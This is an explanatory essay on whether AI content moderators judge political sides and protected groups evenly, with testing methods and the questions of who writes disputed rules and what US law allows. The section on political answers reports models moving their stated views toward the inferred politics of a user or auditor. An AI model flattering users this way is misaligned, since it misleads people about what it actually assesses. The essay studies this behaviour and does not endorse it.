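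A forum could try to make moderators' biases cancel out by recruiting equal numbers of committed partisans from each side. In the blog experiment, such partisans deleted 30% of opponents' comments and 16% of their own side's, so if comments were assigned at random, each side would lose 23% on average. But a polite comment would still be nearly twice as likely to be deleted if an opponent reviewed it. Weakly fused people deleted about 20% of comments from both sides, which achieved the same balance without making the outcome depend on who was on duty. If a platform replaces thousands of moderators who lean in different directions with one language model, any lean in that model would affect every thread, with no opposing moderators to offset it.

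## Do language models judge both political sides alike?

Chatbots tend to lean left when people ask them about politics. This is a reason to check whether they also favor the left when they moderate other people's comments, but it doesn't show that they do. A model that argues for taking in more asylum seekers might still treat insults from both sides alike, while a model with no detectable opinions might be harsher on one side.

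### Political answers and rulings

The Washington Post put political questions to six leading models. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of the answers from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 contained only left-leaning arguments, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of cases.

Models also adjust their answers to the person asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models answered three sets of survey questions and leaned left on all of them. When the questions appeared to come from a conservative Republican, the answers moved right eight times as far as they moved left for a progressive Democrat. This may be partly because a model that starts on the left has less room to move further left. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) randomly varied the user's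 politics across 7,500 conversations with six systems. On abortion, GPT mirrored every user's view, Grok accommodated only conservatives, and Claude answered strongly conservative users 35% of the time but almost never answered anyone else.

An AI moderator usually has no such user to please. It receives a policy prompt and a thread in which several people disagree, so it is unclear how much of this behaviour would carry over.

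Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the digital spectrum*, measured both the opinions and the rulings of language models. They gave eight open models the Political Compass Test, a 62-item questionnaire that places people on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. They repeated it in 300 variations of wording, language and answer format. Most models came out left-leaning and libertarian on average, but the test's format changed the results considerably. A model that answers at random lands in the centre, so a "centrist" score may only mean that the model is weak.

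The researchers then asked the models to detect hate speech while adopting political personas. The personas had modest effects compared with those of the model's size and the group under attack, and a persona's position on the compass did not translate simply into a bias in its rulings. The researchers assigned these opinions, so the results bear only indirectly on the opinions a model has by default. Still, they give little support for choosing a fair moderator by its questionnaire score.

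### How a tilt gets in

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. If most authors in that collection use "racist" as a description and "traitor" as an insult, the model may learn to treat the two words the same way, whatever it later says about immigration policy.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the text used in the first stage of training three open models. Only about 5% of the documents had a political leaning, but left-leaning ones outnumbered right-leaning ones by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. For one model, they could also examine data from the later stages. The ratio was 6.28 to one in the examples of good responses used for fine-tuning, and 4.46 to one in the data for preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses.

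Across eight policy issues, the stances in the training text correlated strongly with the models' own (r = 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match). Eight issues is a small sample, and a correlation doesn't prove that the text caused the stances. But most of the models already showed the pattern before any fine-tuning, which points towards the text as the cause. Ceron and colleagues used language models to label the documents, and when checked against human labels, those labels missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

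Preference training can add its own political bias. Developers often train a reward model to predict which responses people will prefer, then adjust the chatbot to score well with it. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, cite research in which some reward models favoured left-leaning statements even when trained on statements verified as true rather than on people's preferences. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026), an overall measure of bias, which does not capture political direction, rose from 35.8% after fine-tuning to 46.2% after preference training and 51.5% after a further round of reinforcement learning.

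A forum can itself introduce bias through its policy prompt. For example, a newspaper might illustrate its ban on personal attacks only with insults that one side uses. Omissions can matter too. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) added a written definition of hate speech to the instructions for four models. The definition listed sex as a protected characteristic, but the models that had been missing hateful statements about women still missed them. It didn't mention immigrants, and one model began to miss attacks on them. Naming a group in the rules therefore may not protect it, but leaving it out may do harm.

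### Models told to play a partisan

A policy prompt can also assign the model a persona, such as "you are a moderator for a progressive community". Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested the effect of politically extreme personas. They took 200,000 synthetic descriptions of people, had six models answer the Political Compass Test in the role of each, and kept 400 of the most extreme personas per model. The models then judged the same content repeatedly, each time as a different persona.

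Political personas barely changed overall accuracy. On 10,000 general statements, for instance, the model Qwen2.5-32B scored 80.8% without a persona and 81.3% on average with one. But the share of statements it flagged as hateful ranged from 28% to 33% depending on the persona's politics. Flagging more statements catches more real hate speech but also wrongly flags more statements that aren't hateful, and these effects can cancel out in the accuracy figure.

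The differences were much larger on 688 Reddit posts that attacked political groups. The table gives the share of attacks on each US party that the three text models flagged as hateful.

| Model | Target of the attack | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Democrats | 49.8% | 44.4% |
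| Qwen2.5-32B | Republicans | 45.1% | 51.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Democrats | 54.8% | 41.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Republicans | 51.2% | 40.6% |

In the two larger models, each set of personas judged attacks on its own side more harshly. But in the smallest model, the left-wing personas flagged more of everything, including attacks on Republicans, so the persona changed how strict the model was without making it favor its own side. Civelli and colleagues suspect that this bias grows with model size, although three models from two families are too few to establish that.

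Human labellers had judged all 688 posts hateful, so the experiment shows how often each persona missed a real attack but not how often it would wrongly remove a harmless comment. The test of separation, which compares comments that are equal under the rules, requires both rates.

Models differ in how easily a political persona sways them. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared models that had heavy safety training with "uncensored" ones that had very little. The safety-trained models were harder to sway with political personas and classified hate speech more accurately, with 69.0% strict accuracy against 64.1%. Selvaganapathy and Nasim caution against crediting safety training alone, because the models also differed in other ways. All of the models handled irony badly and were overconfident.

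These results show that models follow instructions to be partisan, but not how they rule without a persona. Measuring that would require separate no-persona figures for attacks on Democrats and on Republicans, and Civelli and colleagues report only overall accuracy for that condition. The University of Queensland's *How AI bias can creep into online content moderation* (2026) presents the study as evidence of a risk that different models will lean towards certain perspectives. The risk is plausible, but the experiment demonstrates it only for models with assigned politics.

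### When the model knows who is speaking

A moderator may also see a username, a profile or a party badge next to a comment. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025), in *LLMs as annotators*, tested how party labels affect models' judgments. They asked four models from OpenAI and Meta to classify 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos as positive, negative or neutral towards immigration. They gave each model every statement five times, once with no party named and once attributed to each of four parties.

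Attributing a statement to the Greens made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to classify it as positive, while attributing it to the far-right Freedom Party made them 17.2 points more likely to classify it as negative. Human coders in an earlier version of the experiment responded only to the party labels at the two extremes, but the models also responded to the centre-left and centre-right labels.

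It is sometimes sensible to interpret a statement in light of the speaker's party. "We should take care of the situation with the immigrants" means something different from a Green than from a nationalist, and a good reader would use the clue. But the same habit is dangerous in a moderator. A model that reads Lena's remark about a night outdoors as a threat only when she wears a certain party's badge is treating equal comments unequally. Vallejo Vera and Driggers did not test moderation rulings like this. Party labels had no systematic effect on their second set of statements, which were mostly about less divisive subjects, so the problem may be worst in the threads where people are quickest to suspect bias.

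Germani and Spitale varied the supposed author's nationality instead of party. Four models gave 192,000 ratings of how far they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 topics, each shown under ten conditions. With no source given, average agreement was above 90%. It fell in all four models when the statements were attributed to "a person from China", and fell most in DeepSeek's Chinese-made model. That model rated its agreement with one text in favour of Taiwanese independence at 85% when the text was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China, on the grounds that someone from China should support the One-China principle. The example shows how a model can penalise people for departing from the views it associates with their group, although the models were rating their agreement, not making moderation decisions.

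Models can also favour one side when they choose what people see. In *Polarization by Default*, Pagan, Barrie and colleagues (2026) had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pick the top ten posts from pools of 100, and repeated this 540,000 times with six prompts. On posts from Twitter/X, where users' profiles often showed their politics, the models picked left-leaning users more often than their share of the posts would predict, even though right-leaning users were the largest group. The pattern persisted under most of the prompts. The posts also differed in content, so the profiles may not fully explain the pattern.

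### Rulings with no persona and no label

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested seven systems without giving any of them a persona. These included chat models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two dedicated moderation tools from OpenAI and Mistral, and Google's Perspective. The researchers built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates, combining 125 groups with hateful, neutral or positive phrases so that the same insult appeared with each group.

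The systems disagreed widely. For hateful sentences about "woke people", average scores on a scale from 0 to 1 ran from 0.417 for OpenAI's moderation tool to 0.943 for Mistral's. Part of that spread may arise because systems can rank sentences identically but give them different scores. But the gaps between groups varied too. OpenAI's moderation tool scored attacks on Christians at 0.814, almost twice its score for attacks on woke people, while the same company's GPT-4o scored them at 0.588 and 0.464 respectively. A forum that switched from one of these OpenAI products to the other could therefore change which groups it protects.

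Every system for which Fasching and Lelkes quote both figures scored attacks on Christians higher than attacks on woke people. Most hate-speech policies protect people on the basis of religion, and few protect them for being woke, so a system that applied such a policy perfectly would also produce a gap. The gap therefore doesn't show that the systems all lean right.

The systems also disagreed about praise. For positive sentences about "alt-right members", Mistral's moderation tool gave an average score of 0.957 and GPT-4o gave 0.000. Mistral's tool seems to have reacted to the group's name, regardless of what the sentence said about it. A forum that used the tool to enforce a conduct rule would in effect be enforcing a content rule against supporting the alt-right.

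The models in that study date from 2024. In September 2026, Wang and Song ran a stricter comparison, again without personas, on four newer models, including DeepSeek Flash and Hy4 Preview. They filled each of 421 sentence templates with seven groups, among them women, Muslims, Black people and immigrants. All four models did very well by the usual standard, with balanced accuracy above 95%. Balanced accuracy averages the scores on hateful and harmless sentences so that the more common kind doesn't dominate. But changing only the group changed the verdict on 10.5% of the hateful templates for Hy4, 6.2% for DeepSeek, 2.2% for GLM and 0.9% for MiniMax.

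Hy4 missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, it explained the sentence away as personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, but cited protected status when the identical sentence named another group. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) warns that such explanations may not describe what produced the verdict, but they at least show that Hy4's stated standard changed from one group to the next.

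Hy4 also missed attacks on immigrants more often, by 2.9 points. For example, it classed the claim that allowing more immigrants into government "will ruin our country" as legitimate comment on policy. The benchmark labeled the claim hateful, though many people would agree with Hy4's classification.

Wang and Song swapped protected groups, not political parties. No published study appears to have done the same with left and right on current models, without a persona, and counted the resulting removals. The evidence shows that current models can treat otherwise identical sentences differently depending on the target, but not whether they favour one political side when they moderate.

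### The side-swapped test

A forum can run the missing test itself with side-swapped pairs, which are two comments that differ only in which political side speaks or is attacked. For example, Marta's insult, "Anyone who backs the plan is stupid or being paid to back it," becomes "Anyone who opposes the plan is stupid or being paid to oppose it." The forum runs the model on each comment separately, using its real policy prompt and giving no sign that the other comment exists.

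In an invented trial with 500 pairs, each containing one attack on the left and one on the right, the results might look like this:

| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same ruling on both comments | 410 |
| Only the attack on the left removed | 60 |
| Only the attack on the right removed | 30 |

The 410 pairs with matching rulings contain no sign of favouritism. If the model has no lean, each of the other 90 pairs is like a coin toss and should fall about 45 each way. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, measures how far the actual split is from even:

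(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

A model with no lean would produce a value of 10 or more only about twice in a thousand such trials (p ≈ 0.002), so the forum can conclude that its model protects the left more than the right on these pairs. The size of the bias is the difference in removal rates. Across the 500 pairs, the model removed 30 more attacks on the left than on the right, so an attack on the left was 6 percentage points more likely to be removed.

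The result depends heavily on the number of pairs. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 12 to 6 and the statistic would be only 2, a value that chance would match or exceed about 16% of the time. A small newspaper that tests 100 pairs and finds "no significant bias" may have tested too few to detect it.

A model can favour each side equally often and still judge inconsistently. If it treats the two comments differently in 90 of 500 pairs, favouring the left in 45 and the right in 45, McNemar's test finds no bias towards either side. The model may still favour the left on immigration and the right on taxes, or its rulings on borderline comments may be erratic. Counting the results by topic would reveal the first problem, and running each comment several times would reveal the second, because rulings on the same comment would sometimes differ.

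Because the two comments in a pair are equal under the rules, the forum can test for separation without settling which side breaks the rules more often. The drawback is that real comments don't come in pairs, so a model can pass the test and still enforce a lopsided rule, such as a ban on "racist" but not on "traitor".

### Pairs that are not really equal

The test depends on the two comments being equivalent, and in many swaps they aren't. Owen called Marta a racist, and Marta has no obvious equivalent insult to use against him. She could call him a traitor, but people on the two sides would disagree about which word is worse. Facts can also make the comments unequal. "Your leader is a convicted criminal" may be true of one party's leader and defamatory about the other's, in which case a careful moderator should treat the comments differently. And some insults are so closely associated with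 one side that the swapped version sounds like a joke.

Changing even one word can alter a statement's meaning. One of Wang and Song's templates, when filled in with "women", becomes "I really can't stand women like you", which a reader might reasonably take as a remark to one particular woman. That defence of Hy4 is much weaker for another statement it missed, which called women in general "sickening".

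To deal with this, the forum could show each pair to people from both sides before anyone sees the model's rulings, and keep only the pairs whose two versions both groups consider equally bad. It could also report strict swaps, where only the name of the party changes, separately from looser ones. If the lean shows up only in the looser pairs, it may come from the pairs rather than the model.

A test made up only of strict swaps would be too easy, because a model is least likely to change its judgment on crude insults with a party name attached. In the study by Civelli and colleagues, the personas of Llama-3.1-70B disagreed at least once on 42% of the general statements and 96% of the political ones, so a fair test needs plenty of difficult political cases.

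### What the developers test

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish tests of political bias in what the model itself says. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five wordings per topic that range from charged liberal to charged conservative. Another model grades the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models. Charged liberal questions biased the answers more than charged conservative ones did.

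OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. This figure can't be compared directly with the Washington Post's 80%, because the two have different denominators, standards and models. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics. If one response in a thousand dealt with a political question, 0.01% of all responses would be 10% of the political ones.

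Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) comes closer to the side-swapped method. It uses 1,350 pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing sides, such as an essay supporting a Democratic health policy and one supporting a Republican health policy, and checks whether the model helps equally with both. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. The comparison was not entirely fair because some models ran with their developer's standing instructions and others ran without them.

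Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and a model may not spot a bias it shares. Anthropic checked its grades against GPT-5's, and the two models agreed on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed with each other on 85%. The models' agreement is reassuring only if they don't miss the same biases. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* adds that the graders differed most on Llama 4, and that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one response sounded helpful but didn't do what the user had asked.

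Anthropic also publishes its instructions for political topics. Claude should avoid unsolicited opinions, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and be able to state each side's case in words that side would accept. Anthropic trains Claude to answer so that nobody could identify it as conservative or liberal.

A score of 95% doesn't prove that Claude would moderate a newspaper's debates evenly. Helping equally with two essays is a different task from ruling equally on two insults, and a moderator can't stay neutral by declining to say whether Owen broke the rule. A newspaper that writes its own policy prompt would also be using a setup that nobody has tested. Anthropic tested Claude with the standing instructions from its own chat app, and reports that such instructions can change the results appreciably. It doesn't require businesses that build on the model to follow the same standards.

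### Hiding the author

The simplest remedy for bias based on identity is to hide the identity from the model. *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) used GPT-4.1 to score politicians' tweets for incivility without giving it the author's name, party or country. The paper also instructed the model to judge the author's manner, not whether the claim was true or agreeable.

Withholding the party label works better than telling the model to disregard it. When Vallejo Vera and Driggers added an instruction not to take the party into account, the labels still influenced the answers. Hiding the labels removes that influence completely, but not any bias triggered by the comment itself, which can reveal its writer's politics.

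Hiding the author also has a drawback, because a moderator who can't tell who is speaking will tend to remove slurs that members of a minority sometimes use for their own group in a friendly way. Wang and Song traced most of the apparent differences in wrongly flagged content to such reclaimed slurs. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, which reports on Germani and Spitale's study, suggests a compromise of running the model twice, once with the source and once without. A forum could let the ruling stand when the two results agree and send the comment to a person when they don't. Since each ruling then takes two runs, the forum might reserve this method for divisive subjects.

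### Asking several models

Fasching and Lelkes recommend combining several models to even out differences between groups, although they did not test the idea. In principle, this can greatly reduce errors. If three models each misjudge 10% of comments and their mistakes are unrelated, at least two will be wrong on the same comment, and so will the majority vote, only 2.8% of the time (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, plus 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If all three always fail on the same comments, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time, and the forum pays three times as much without any gain in accuracy.

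The available evidence suggests that different models tend to make the same mistakes. In Wang and Song's tests, all four models failed on the same item 9.5 times as often as they would have by chance. In many of these cases, the models counted abuse aimed at an individual as hate speech and the benchmark did not, so the shared errors may reflect a common definition of hate speech more than a common flaw. The models would still err together on a forum whose rule differs from that definition. Germani and Spitale's models also agreed closely with one another's statements when the source wasn't given.

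Choosing models with different political leanings might help. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) selected its AI judges partly for ideological diversity, including a model from the French company Mistral that the paper describes as centrist by default. This is a reasonable precaution, but it assumes that a model's answers to political questions predict how it judges other people's texts, and there is little evidence for that.

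Opposing personas are another way to get diversity out of a single model. In Civelli and colleagues' figures for Llama-3.1-70B, the left-wing personas flagged attacks on Democrats 9 points more often than attacks on Republicans, and the right-wing personas had a gap of 19 points the other way. Averaged together, they flagged attacks on Republicans about 5 points more often, and even that gap may reflect differences between the posts, which were not matched. Both personas would judge every comment, whereas a forum with partisan moderators may leave each comment to whichever one is on duty. Nobody seems to have tested this as a method of moderation.

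Disagreement between models or personas may be more useful than the majority's verdict, because it shows which comments a person should look at. Asking a model how sure it is would be a poor substitute, since Selvaganapathy and Nasim found the models so overconfident that their stated certainty was unreliable.

### Changing the model or its instructions

The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that Andrew Hall, a political economist there, and two coauthors found that users overwhelmingly see a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. They found that a small change to the prompt made many models more neutral and more trusted. Training can also target differences in how a model treats the two sides. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses a grader that compares a model's responses on a left-wing and a right-wing topic and scores any asymmetry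 from 0 to 2.

Both methods deal with what a model says about politics, so a forum that uses them for moderation should run its side-swapped pairs before and after adopting them, and again whenever the supplier updates the model. It should also check that the model still catches real attacks, since a model that removes nothing would also treat both sides alike.

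## What if the two sides disagree about the rule itself?

A model can pass every side-swapped test and still enforce a rule that one side rejects. Suppose the newspaper runs a story about changing rooms at the town pool. Dana, a transgender woman, comments that she has used the women's room for years without trouble. Colin replies, "He is a man, and men shouldn't be in there." The newspaper bans personal attacks, so its moderator has to decide whether misgendering Dana (referring to her as a gender she does not identify with) is a personal attack.

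People who want the comment removed say that Dana is a woman and that calling her a man in public degrades her personally, whatever Colin thinks about changing rooms. He could make his whole case about the pool, they say, without calling her a man. If the newspaper lets the comment stand, transgender readers have to put up with humiliation to join a discussion about their own lives.

People who want it left up say that sex is a fact about the body and that the argument about changing rooms is about sex. On their view "he" is accurate, and Colin may bear Dana no ill will. They say a rule that made him write "she" would force him to assert something he believes is false and to concede the point under debate. They also say that women who want single-sex spaces can't explain why if they may not say who is male.

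Equal application doesn't help here, because removing every such comment and leaving every one up would both be consistent. A side-swapped pair doesn't help either. If Dana called Colin "she", that would be rude but wouldn't express a position in the debate, so the two comments aren't equivalent.

Either ruling relies on a premise that one side disputes. Removing the comment means assuming that misgendering injures a person in a way that ordinary disagreement does not. If the newspaper leaves it up, it assumes that strangers can dispute Dana's gender to her face without attacking her. To defend removal, the newspaper might say that it bans "he" as a discourtesy, much as it bans swearing, and takes no view on what a woman is. Colin would answer that nobody asks Dana's supporters to adopt his vocabulary. To defend leaving the comment up, the newspaper might say that it tolerates the comment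 without agreeing with it. That may be true of Colin's opinion about the pool, but the newspaper has still ruled that "he" is not an attack, which Dana disputes.

A compromise can narrow the disagreement. The newspaper could allow the general claim that transgender women are men but forbid readers to misgender one another, or ask everyone to use names instead of pronouns. Many people on both sides could probably accept that. But Colin could no longer apply his view to the person he is arguing with, and Dana would still have to read that women like her are men.

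Platforms have made different choices about misgendering. Twitter banned deliberate misgendering in 2018 but dropped the ban in 2023. In April 2025, a majority of the Oversight Board agreed with Meta that two videos misgendering transgender people could stay up.

### Leaving "hateful" to the model

Platforms often state their rules in broad words. *Second Amended Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), filed by the technology trade associations NetChoice and CCIA, quotes several examples: Nextdoor does not tolerate "hateful language", Pinterest is no place for "hateful" content, and X prohibits "hateful conduct". Large platforms usually add detailed guidance to these broad rules. A small forum that puts only "remove hateful comments" in its policy prompt has not told the model what to do about Colin.

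The model will still decide, using whatever sense of "hateful" it picked up in training, so its developer's choices, including accidental ones, become the newspaper's rule. Systems differed widely in the tests by Fasching and Lelkes, so the newspaper could change its rule on misgendering without rewriting it, by switching suppliers or accepting an update.

Undefined words cause trouble for human moderators too. In *Diverse Perspectives Can Mitigate Political Bias in Crowdsourced Content Moderation*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2023) asked online workers in the US to label ten posts each, after telling them that a real website was banning all political content. The posts came from accounts that Twitter had linked to a Russian disinformation campaign. Some workers saw only the question "Is this political?", while others had to apply Twitter's written policy. The researchers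 judged the workers' answers against labels that two experts had already given the posts.

The table shows precision, the share of posts a group flagged as political that the experts also considered political.

| Workers | No definition | Written policy |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 81% | 79% |
| Democrats | 72% | 78% |
| Others | 63% | 81% |

The written policy nearly closed the gap. But a worker's party made no statistically significant difference to their overall chance of labelling a post correctly, so the first column is weak evidence of partisan bias. Whether a post is political is also a less contentious question than whether it is hateful. And a definition can help people apply a rule in the same way without persuading any of them that the rule is good.

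A forum can decide disputed cases itself by writing rules for them into the model's prompt. It might tell the model to remove comments that misgender another reader, or not to remove a comment for that reason alone. To check that the model follows the written rule, the forum can test the same comments under both versions. If the model removes Colin's comment both times, its default is overriding the rule. Running the vague prompt many times would not reveal this, because a model with a firm default can be as consistent as one following a clear instruction.

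### Agreement about extreme cases

People may agree more about hate speech than the public debate suggests, at least when it is blatant. *Ideology and free speech values predict content moderation preferences* (Theocharis, Kosmidis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13,475 people in ten countries. Each read a post that called its targets "filthy animals" and said they "should be punished". The researchers randomly varied whether the post attacked someone over ethnicity, gender or sexual orientation.

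Overall, 72.4% wanted the platform to remove the post or suspend the account. Another 21.1% preferred a warning label or reduced reach, and about 7% would have done nothing. Support for removal or suspension varied little by target, at 69.2% for gender, 71.9% for sexual orientation and 74.2% for ethnicity. It varied much more by country, from 56.1% in the United States to 82.1% in France.

In most of the countries, people on the right were less likely than people on the left to support removal or suspension. South Africa and Slovakia had no clear gap between people near the two ends of the political scale. Elsewhere, the gap ranged from 14 percentage points in France to 24 in the UK. In all ten countries, people who put protection from harm first were more likely to want removal or suspension than those who put free speech first. The difference was 11 points in Slovakia and 30 in Sweden and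 the United States.

Theocharis and colleagues chose an extreme post so that everyone would react to the same clear violation. Colin's comment doesn't call for punishment or compare anyone to an animal, so the newspaper can't use the 72.4% figure to estimate how many people would remove it. The differences between countries are still a problem for a global platform. Even in an easy case, a single rule will seem too strict to many Americans or too lax to most people in France, and a model's built-in standard for "hateful" cannot suit both.

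### Who should write the rule?

The simplest arrangement is to let the platform's owner decide. Readers then know whom to blame, and the same rule applies everywhere. But the owner holds all the power and can reverse the rule overnight. Members of a minority can complain, campaign or leave, and their complaints have more influence if advertisers or journalists take them up.

A community can instead write its own rules. Reddit combines the two approaches. According to NetChoice and CCIA's complaint, volunteer moderators enforce each community's rules, and Reddit's staff enforce a further set across the whole site. Letting communities write rules gives power to whoever founded the community or has time to run it. A transgender member of a group that allows misgendering can argue for a change, and so can a member who shares Colin's view in a group that bans it. If they lose, they can start another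 group. That is easy enough on Reddit, but it doesn't much help someone who wants to discuss the town pool with the rest of the town.

Personal filters avoid the need for a common rule by letting each reader choose what to see. Dana could hide comments that misgender people, and Colin's comment would remain visible to everyone else. Users gain power, but so does whoever sets the default, because many people never change their settings. The filter also does no more for Dana than keep her from reading the comment. Her neighbours can still read it, and she can't answer a comment she doesn't see.

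A politically balanced panel may simply split on an issue like misgendering, even if it looks fairer. A panel with three members from each side could vote 3–3 on Colin's comment. The comment would then stay if removing it takes a majority, or go if keeping it does, so whoever wrote the tie-breaking rule would have decided the case. The person who picks the sides also has a lot of power, because a feminist on the left who agrees with Colin, or a conservative who agrees with Dana, may have nobody on the panel who represents them.

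Thebault-Spieker and colleagues tested something close to a mixed panel. They combined the labels of two or three workers who never met, and treated a post as political if any one of them said it was. Teams with mixed politics had more than twice the odds of labelling a post correctly. Under the written policy, 95% of the posts flagged by teams of Democrats and Republicans were political, compared with 89% for all-Democrat teams and 75% for all-Republican teams. But without the policy, every post that all-Republican teams flagged was political.

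These results warrant caution. The teams reportedly found only 41% of the political posts without the policy and 35% with it, although individual workers had found more than two-thirds. This is odd because a rule that requires only one vote should catch at least as many posts as a typical member catches alone. The participant numbers are also inconsistent. The paper gives a final sample of 468, but subtracting the exclusions it lists from the 627 workers hired leaves 281. The larger limitation is that experts supplied a correct answer for each post in the experiment. Mixed teams may help to correct mistakes about a settled rule, but no expert can supply the correct answer on whether Colin attacked Dana.

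In jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, a forum explicitly chooses whose judgments count. The developer first collects toxicity labels from many people and some facts about each person. A model then learns to predict how each of them would label a new comment. The forum specifies a jury, for example twelve people, half of them women and a quarter transgender. The software draws juries that fit this description, predicts every juror's label and combines the results into a ruling. When Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to compose juries, their choices changed 14% of the classifications.

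Whoever allocates the jury's seats can largely determine the result, even though the model counts the votes. Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another would call Colin's comment an attack. A jury with eight members from the first group and four from the second would cast an average of 6.8 votes for removal (8 × 0.7 + 4 × 0.3), a majority of the twelve. With the seats reversed, the average falls to 5.2 (4 × 0.7 + 8 × 0.3), and the comment stays.

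At least that person has to state the allocation openly, unlike someone who writes "remove hateful comments". A forum can also give a small group more seats than its share of the population, which helps if its members are frequent targets of abuse. The system predicts individuals' views rather than group averages, so it can preserve some of the disagreement within a group. But simulated jurors can't persuade one another, object to the question or notice that the model has predicted their views wrongly. The model is also likely to be least accurate for small groups, because it has the fewest labels from them. Real juries can deliberate. Thebault-Spieker and colleagues cite an experiment in which online juries that deliberated reached consistent decisions when the trials were repeated.

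A forum can also simulate a jury with a language model, describing twelve people in a prompt and asking the model to answer as each of them, without collecting thousands of labels. But Civelli and colleagues found that giving a model a political persona sometimes only makes it stricter, so a politically balanced jury of personas might not represent how the two sides actually judge.

### One-sided forums and a single reading of the rules

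One objection to community rules is that they sort people into camps. If one forum bans misgendering and another allows it, Dana's supporters will gather in the first and Colin's in the second, and each forum will lose the people who might have challenged its rule. In the simulation by Huang and colleagues, biased removals made Reddit communities more one-sided. This supports the concern, although the simulation modelled moderators' bias, not differences in written rules.

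How much this matters depends on what the forum is for. A support group for transgender people has good reason not to allow debate about whether its members are who they say they are, and a group campaigning for single-sex spaces has good reason to let members express the belief behind its campaign. People who leave the town's only newspaper have nowhere else to discuss the pool with their neighbours, so the newspaper has a stronger reason to choose a rule that both sides can tolerate, even if neither likes it. A platform that hosts many groups can also limit local rules, for example by banning threats in every group.

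Using the same model everywhere creates the opposite problem. Suppose Colin posts his comment on ten forums, each equally likely to allow or forbid it. If the forums decide independently, all ten will remove it about once in a thousand cases (0.5 to the power of 10). If all ten use the same model with the same vague prompt, the chance is one in two, because the model's default applies on every forum. Likewise, if the model wrongly classified a comment by Dana as abusive, all ten forums would remove it.

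Both problems can occur together. Communities might write different rules and attract different members, yet all use one model that applies the same definition of "civil" or "hateful". Clear local rules with examples from earlier cases would help, as long as the model follows them. A forum could also choose a different supplier from other forums, but this would help less if models from different companies tend to make the same mistakes, as Wang and Song found.

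### What US law allows

In 2021 Texas passed HB 20, which forbids platforms with more than 50 million monthly US users from removing or demoting posts because of the viewpoint they express. RCFP's *NetChoice v. Paxton* points out that the law does not define "viewpoint". A platform could not remove Colin's comment for saying "he is a man" if that is a viewpoint, but it probably could if that is a personal attack. The law would therefore leave the same dispute to the courts. A Florida law from the same year restricts how platforms treat political candidates and requires platforms to apply their own standards consistently.

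In *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024, the Supreme Court sent the cases about both laws back to the lower courts because they had not examined the full range of activities the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform is expressing itself when it applies its own standards to a feed such as Facebook's, and that the government may not decide "what counts as the right balance of private expression". A US platform can therefore probably adopt either Dana's rule or Colin's. EPIC's *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class of Online* reads the protection more narrowly, as covering the enforcement of guidelines that express a platform's values, and notes that the government may still regulate that enforcement in some ways.

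CCIA, one of the associations that sued, says the lawsuits stopped both laws from taking effect. But Texas could briefly enforce its law in May 2022, before the Supreme Court intervened. In November 2024 an appeals court told the trial court to gather evidence on how platforms' algorithms, automated tools and human reviewers work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *NetChoice LLC v. Paxton* still lists the Texas case as ongoing.

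An AI moderator could weaken a platform's legal position. In a separate opinion in *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett imagined owners who "hand the reins to an AI tool" and simply ask it to remove "hateful" content. She asked whether any human has made an expressive choice if a language model decides what is hateful. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a law blog that reproduced the opinion, suggests that the First Amendment might not fully protect that kind of moderation. This gives a US platform a legal reason, as well as a practical one, to spell out its rule on cases like Colin's.

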